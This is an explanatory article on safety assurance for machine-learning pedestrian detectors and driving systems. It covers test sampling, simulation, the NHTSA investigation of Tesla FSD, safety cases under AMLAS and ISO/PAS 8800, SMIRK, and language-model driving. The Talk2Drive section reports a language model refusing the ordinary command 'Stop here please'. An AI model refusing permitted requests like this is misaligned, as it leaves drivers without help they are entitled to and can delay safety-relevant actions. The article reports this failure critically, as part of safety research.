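Goldman and Tsotsos also note that if a hospital tests a network on every X-ray it takes in a year, the images can serve as a random sample for that hospital, provided that the next year is similar. A car maker could similarly draw random moments from all of a customer fleet's drives within the ODD. The sample would represent those customers and roads in that year. It would contain very few rare cases, such as people lying in the road, so the team would still need to test those separately.

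Those extra tests make the overall average misleading unless the team corrects it. If a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night, a test set with equal numbers of daytime and nighttime pedestrians gives a miss rate of 6%. If only one real encounter in five happens at night, the rate in traffic is 0.8 · 2% + 0.2 · 10% = 3.6%. To make the correction, the team needs reliable figures on how often each condition occurs and, as Goldman and Tsotsos point out, test cases selected essentially at random within each condition.

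BMW's framework answers part of their criticism. Werling and colleagues use fleet data to estimate how often one defined scenario occurs and how its speeds, distances and angles vary, rather than trying to measure accuracy over all possible images. They then draw 1,000 random cases from that distribution and re-enact them on a test track, so the selection is random for the variables they measured.

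Goldman and Tsotsos would reply that the re-enactments randomise speed, distance and angle, but not the scenery around the track, the look of the dummy target or the state of the windscreen, and a camera network can react to any of these. The method is therefore more convincing for radar, whose signal depends mostly on geometry and materials, than for a pedestrian detector. Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a network reaches its decisions instead of relying on accuracy, but that is hard when nobody can interpret the weights. A car maker is better off with a random sample from its own fleet and a stated list of assumptions than with a large collection of images chosen for convenience or no estimate.

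### What simulation adds

Engineers can simulate a child running into the road ten thousand times without endangering anyone, changing only the light or the car's speed between runs. They can do this in two quite different ways.

The first approach leaves out images. Werling and colleagues draw a detection distance for each sensor from distributions measured on the track, then calculate whether the car stops in time. In their example, 100,000 simulated cases of the partly blocked lane gave a probability of severe or fatal injury of 0.000056 per case. If such a case occurs once every 50 hours, that is 1.1 injuries per million hours, about seven times the assumed rate for human drivers on all such drives. In the simulation, the car's speed contributed most to the risk, and more accurate braking control would hardly reduce it. The remedy was to limit how much faster the car may drive than the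 traffic in the neighbouring lane.

The result came with a 95% confidence interval of about ±19%, but this covers only the randomness of the simulation. Engineers can narrow it by running more cases, which does nothing to correct a wrong detection distance. The size of such an error matters because the collision speed depends on it steeply:

*v*_crash = √(*v*₀² − 2 · *a* · *d*)

where *v*₀ is the initial speed, *a* the deceleration and *d* the distance left when braking begins. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs 20.7 metres to stop. If the detector finds a pedestrian at 21 metres in the simulation, the car stops in time. If it finds her 10% later on a real road, at 18.9 metres, the car hits her at about 18 km/h.

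The second way is to generate camera images and feed them to the detector. This tests the network itself, including under combinations of conditions that nobody has photographed, but the result depends on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. Ullrich and colleagues value simulation because it can produce dangerous scenarios safely, but warn that inaccuracies in the simulation can undermine the evidence. They recommend a gradual return to real tests, improving both the simulator and the system during the process.

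No general figure exists for how well simulated results transfer to the road, probably because this varies by condition. In the corruption tests described earlier, scores in simulated snow predicted scores in real snow fairly well, but the link was weak for fog. A team therefore has to check each condition separately, for example by re-creating 200 track tests in the simulator and comparing the detection distances. If the distances agree in daylight but differ at night, the team can use the simulator for daylight scenarios but has to rely on real images for the rest.

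### Evidence from the road

Tesla's camera-based driver assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD), shows what can happen when a system doesn't detect that conditions have become too difficult. The driver has to supervise it, and a "degradation detection" function is supposed to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2024 after a 2021 Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The original case also covered three other crashes. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that this step means the agency has found enough information to suggest a real and significant safety problem.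 It is not yet a finding that the cars are defective.

NHTSA's analysis of Tesla FSD covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. The system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla updated the function after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

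The perception network and the function meant to warn about its limits seem to have failed in the same conditions, a risk for any supervisor that depends on the camera it monitors. A warning must also leave the driver enough time to react. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in one second, so an alert just before impact is useless even if it counts as a correct detection in a test.

快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article relaying reporting by the news site Electrek, describes a July request for information in the investigation, with a deadline of 12 August. The request includes questions about a 2024 change that turned the alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (October 2026) describes the analysis as continuing, and no recall over reduced visibility appears to have followed so far.

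To calculate a failure rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles, an analyst would need to know how many miles the cars drove in glare, fog or dust with the system engaged, and how often drivers prevented a crash. The count may also be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently. Outside researchers can do little to check, since Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were redacted or were requests for redaction.

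A second case concerns the opposite error. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended the investigation in July 2026 because the cars had shown little hazard to drivers. The agency saw little evidence of harm, which doesn't mean that unexpected braking was rare. Its decision is consistent with the ASIL C rating of needless full braking in the hazard analysis, because the rating describes how bad a hard stop on a motorway could be, whereas the investigation considered what had happened on the road.

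Field data can reveal conditions that are too rare for tests before release. If a hazardous situation occurs on average once in 100,000 hours of driving, a test programme of 20,000 hours has an 82% chance of missing it, while a fleet of 500,000 cars that each drive 300 hours a year will meet it about 1,500 times a year. Field data also show how often each condition occurs and how drivers behave once they trust a system. Both can change after release, and Werling and colleagues note that automated cars may themselves alter the traffic around them.

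A BMW team analyses every emergency stop its Level 3 system makes after the driver fails to take over or a fault occurs, and it can block the system on stretches of road where such stops cluster. Werling and colleagues report that the system is operating as expected, but give no figures. This monitoring catches problems that the car detects. When a pedestrian detector misses someone, it logs no pedestrian, so its developers have to look for other signs, such as hard braking by the driver when the detector has reported nobody. They could then add recordings of these events to the tests. They would still not learn of pedestrians whom both the detector and the driver missed and who got out of the way in time.

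## Combining the evidence in a safety case

After these tests, the developers of the pedestrian detector may have miss rates for rain and darkness, a silent corruption rate, robustness results and a false-alarm rate for the supervisor. No formula combines these results into a judgment of whether the car is safe, so developers write a safety case, an argument that connects a claim about the system to the evidence through a series of smaller claims.

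The top claim for the running example could be that the braking function is acceptably safe within its ODD. The developers might split it by hazard, into needless braking and missed pedestrians. For missed pedestrians, they might claim that the detector misses at most 2% of people within 40 metres, and cite results on 10,000 labelled encounters as evidence. They also have to state the context, such as the permitted weather, and the assumptions, such as an attentive driver. Many safety engineers draw the argument as a tree of boxes in Goal Structuring Notation.

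A safety case can fail even if every test result in it is correct, because a result may not support the claim based on it. For example, an assessor cannot infer how a network performs in rain from a 2% miss rate on sunny days. Assessors therefore have to examine the steps between claims as closely as the data.

### AMLAS

The best-known method for building such an argument around a trained model comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, each with its own template for a piece of the argument:

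1. Scoping: engineers decide which safety requirements the component has to meet, without mentioning machine learning. For example, it must identify people on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away.
2. Requirements: they translate these into measurable properties of the model, such as identifying people with an accuracy of at least 93%, whatever their pose.
3. Data: they specify images that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and collect separate sets for development, internal tests and verification.
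4. Learning: they train the model, test it internally and record why they chose it.
5. Verification: they test the model on data that had no influence on its training.
6. Deployment: they integrate the model into the system and test it there.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the model fails verification in fog, the team may need more images of fog, or a requirement that excludes driving in fog.

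AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. Its top claim is that the component meets the safety requirements given to it, on the explicit assumption that those requirements are correct. The safety case for the whole car has to justify that assumption. A team could therefore complete all six AMLAS stages for a detector that finds people at 50 metres and still have an unsafe car, if the car needs 60 metres to stop.

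### SMIRK, claim by claim

SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for its machine-learning component, with all 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes. The ODD is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian.

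When the system's radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a supervisor runs two checks on the detection. An autoencoder looks for content unlike the training images, and a set of rules tests whether the detection is plausible, for example whether the pedestrian is on the ground. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

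The case starts from two hazards. A driver can usually still brake for a pedestrian whom the system misses, but can do almost nothing about needless braking. Borg and colleagues derived numerical requirements from this analysis and from earlier work, and engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 new images:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
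| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections, but adding the supervisor brought the rate well below it. Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete component meets every requirement, but it fails the written requirement for sequences, under which at most 1% may contain more than one miss. The test report applies a limit of 3% without explaining the difference.

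The supervisor also had a drawback that the averages don't show. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones. The results by pedestrian type show that 2,546 of those correct detections were of adult men, and the only adult man in the verification images is a construction worker. His miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%. The training images contained two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes, so the supervisor probably rejected him because he looked different from them. The project's log of known errors includes distant children and partly visible pedestrians but does not include the construction worker.

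To support the deployment claim, Borg and colleagues ran 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, then repeated them with speeds and distances changed by up to 10%. The car never braked for a shape. It met the criterion for passing by braking for the pedestrian in all 25 original scenarios, but it still hit the pedestrian in two of them.

In one of the two, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s. The car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start would have slowed it to about 6 m/s, so the brakes must have taken effect much later, perhaps because the radar needed time to recognise the danger. The test could not reveal such a delay, because it measured the camera's response from the radar's first warning.

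Several claims in the case have little or no support:

- The component is supposed to perform as required throughout the ODD, but the developers had only eight pedestrian figures, of which three appeared in training. They also excluded people sitting or lying on the road.
- The requirements are supposed to hold during operation. The only support is the supervisor, whose response to an anomaly is to leave the braking to the driver.
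- The simulator represents the intended platform only because SMIRK will never run anywhere else. Even there, every pedestrian has the same radar signature.

The companies involved were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the project removed most of the information about who had contributed what. A car maker could not do that, because an assessor needs to know who is responsible for each claim.

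### The stop-sign detector

The worked example by Hawkins, which the British standards body BSI published, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a detector of stop signs. It uses much the same structure as AMLAS, of which he is the first author. Besides the 95% detection requirement discussed earlier, it requires the detector to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and it appears to allow false detections in up to 1% of frames without a sign. At thirty frames a second, 1% would permit 18 false detections a minute, so the safety of the car depends heavily on the software that tracks signs from frame to frame.

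The next step merges the three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Hawkins notes that developers must justify this threshold, but the example doesn't do so. The step also does not hold in general. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs with no false detections, and never finds the other 10%, has an average precision of 0.90, so it meets the new requirement but violates the original one.

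The detector must also reach 0.90 in all relevant conditions of rain, fog, glare and light, and with damaged or partly hidden signs. The listed levels of these conditions form 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, an average of about 30 images per combination, which is fewer than one per type of sign. Many combinations may be impossible, and the team added synthetic rain, fog and glare, but the example does not show that the images cover all the possible combinations. The images come from Germany, while the car is for British roads. The team removed signs that do not exist in Britain and argued that the cameras were comparable.

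Hawkins reports one numerical verification result. DeepCert, a method that combines tests with formal verification, showed that the chosen model keeps its average precision of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. The example also sets a more meaningful goal, that the detector be no worse in fog than a competent human driver. But Hawkins gives no results from drivers, does not convert the haze setting into metres of visibility, and reports no results for the other conditions.

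The two cases used these methods:

| Method | SMIRK | Stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Formal inspection of requirements | Yes | Not shown |
| Checks on the data | Automated and manual | Manual sampling and analysis of conditions |
| Independent test images | 208,884 | Yes, number not given |
| Robustness | Results by distance, speed and type of pedestrian | Haze, with tests and formal verification |
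| Supervisor | Autoencoder and rules | Possible rejection of poor images before detection |
| Tests of the whole system | In simulation | Not shown |
| Neuron coverage | No | No |
| Hardware fault injection | No | Left to other work |

Hawkins describes a single pass through a process that developers would repeat many times, so gaps are to be expected. The example is useful as a template, but it does not prove that a detector can satisfy ISO/PAS 8800.

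### Does a supervisor make a weak detector acceptable?

Developers may be tempted to argue that a mediocre detector is good enough because a supervisor will catch its mistakes. If the detector misses a fraction *m* of pedestrians and the supervisor catches a fraction *c* of those misses, the remaining rate is

*m* · (1 − *c*)

If a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a supervisor catches 90% of those misses, one pedestrian in 10,000 remains undetected. If the supervisor tends to fail in the same situations as the detector and catches only 30% of the misses, the rate is seven in 10,000.

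The value of *c* has to be measured on the detector's own misses, not with kangaroos or random noise. Suppose 80% of the misses occur in low sun, where the supervisor catches only 15% of them, and it catches 90% of the rest. Then *c* is 0.8 · 0.15 + 0.2 · 0.9, or 0.30. A developer who had tested the supervisor only in good light would have reported 90%. Measuring *c* properly takes a lot of labelled data, because at one miss in 1,000 encounters, a developer needs about 100,000 labelled encounters to collect 100 misses.

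ISO 26262 covers a similar situation with a rule called ASIL decomposition. Developers may replace a requirement at ASIL C with two redundant requirements, at ASIL B and ASIL A, for separate elements. Each element must be able to meet the original requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. The developers must look for common causes of failure, and for failures in one element that would disable the other. A detector and a supervisor that use the same camera, training images and chip have several common causes of failure.

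A supervisor must also run at a point where it can correct the detector's errors. SMIRK's supervisor examines an image only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it can cancel braking but cannot trigger it for a pedestrian the detector missed. For missed pedestrians, *c* is therefore zero, and the supervisor's own mistakes raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. SMIRK also permanently treats an object as an anomaly once the supervisor has rejected it, so one wrong rejection can prevent braking for that person altogether.

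Catching a miss prevents a collision only if the car or its driver reacts to the alarm in time. If they do so for a fraction *a* of the alarms, the rate of pedestrians left unprotected is *m* · (1 − *c* · *a*). With *c* at 0.9 and *a* at 0.5, that rate is 5.5 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if they reacted in time to every alarm.

The argument is much stronger for needless braking, because the car brakes only if the detector and supervisor agree, and SMIRK's supervisor removed 93% of the false detections within 80 metres. However, that test used simple geometric shapes on an empty road, and a real roadside has statues, posters and bicycles. For missed pedestrians, a separate radar-based obstacle detector would be a better second element than a monitor on the same camera, provided that either detector could trigger braking on its own. Hawkins and colleagues accept that redundancy from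 components without machine learning can reduce what developers must demonstrate about the model. They add that anyone who relies on human oversight should allow for people trusting automation too much.

### End-to-end driving and language models

SMIRK's developers could set a limit on missed pedestrians because their network outputs pedestrian detections. An end-to-end model outputs only driving commands. It may slow the car for a bend, a red light or a pedestrian, so developers cannot tell from its output whether it recognised anyone. Some developers also train such models to draw boxes around people, but a correct box does not prove that the driving commands depend on that detection.

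In 2017, Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging end-to-end designs, partly for this reason. The industry has built them anyway, and developers now look for other ways to organise the safety argument. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the end-to-end driving company Wayve, argue in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) that developers can hardly justify such a system by standards alone, because no validated standards for it exist. They also criticise AMLAS for concentrating on the time before release and requiring a great deal of manual work.

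Their proposal divides the argument by phase of work (requirements, verification and validation, and the period after release) instead of by component. Within each phase, developers consider people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment. They also write down "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and either refute them or openly accept the remaining risk. "The training images contain no construction workers" would have been a useful defeater for SMIRK. This structure helps a team notice missing arguments, but it does not supply the evidence that the internal steps of a conventional system would provide.

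Vision-language models, which take images and text and can answer in words or propose a manoeuvre, add a further difficulty. A car maker often buys such a model from a company that trained it for general use, so it has no control over the training data and cannot complete the data and learning stages of AMLAS in the usual way. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), by a team from York and Jaguar Land Rover, examines this problem for language models that carry out spoken commands.

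Talk2Drive is an open-source system in which one model transcribes the driver's speech and a language model selects a script to control the car. It was tested with four language models, using 30 spoken commands for each. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a response took 1.8 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 25 metres. With Claude Opus 4.5, the average was 3.7 seconds, or 51 metres. The slowest response with Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 105 seconds.

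Some of the errors were more worrying than the delays. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. In another run, the driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane, but the transcription was empty and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to move to the left lane.

The models' choices agreed with a simple keyword rule for 57% to 70% of the commands, but this does not measure correctness, because the rule itself selects a lane change for "Please speed up". Feakins and colleagues spoke each command anew each time, so the models did not receive identical text. They present the errors as proof that such failures can happen and make no claim about how often. Newer models may be faster and refuse less, but a developer would still have to show this for every version.

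The team also drew up a safety argument for one hazard, delayed steering. One branch covers latency under SOTIF, and the other covers value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 describes as behaviour that matches human values and the intent people expect of the system. Feakins and colleagues marked as incomplete the goals that existing methods could not support. These include the goal for a safety monitor, because nobody has worked out how the monitor would operate. Showing these gaps is more useful to an assessor than filling them with weak evidence.

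### Component evidence and whole-vehicle evidence

The case for relying only on evidence from the whole vehicle is that a detector's errors hurt people only through what the car does. Chen and colleagues cite the view that safety is a property of the entire system, including the people who use it. SMIRK's two collisions support this view, because they happened even though the network had recognised the pedestrian in the first image it received. Component test scores can also make a system look less safe than it is. Most of SMIRK's remaining false detections were badly fitting boxes around distant children, for whom braking would have been right. In Talk2Drive, the wrong lane change arose from the interaction between two models, and tests of either model alone could easily have missed it.

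The results for the construction worker are the best argument for component tests. He appeared in four of SMIRK's 25 pedestrian scenarios, and the car braked for him every time. If the supervisor wrongly rejects him in 3.8% of cases, the chance of four successes in a row is about 86%, so the scenarios were unlikely to expose the problem. Only the tests on tens of thousands of images revealed it. Component tests also help engineers find the cause of a failure, and developers can run them before a car exists.

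According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to test both the complete AI system and the components that can be tested separately. This is the more convincing position. Component tests can refute a safety claim, but they can support one only together with tests of the whole vehicle. Whole-vehicle tests, however, must cover enormous distances to measure rare failures, so developers who skip component tests lose their most practical way of finding those failures early.

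Developers can recover some of this evidence for an end-to-end model. They can show the model the same street with and without a pedestrian and check whether the planned speed changes. They can also keep a separate emergency brake outside the model, with its own sensor and requirements, and argue for its safety in the conventional way.
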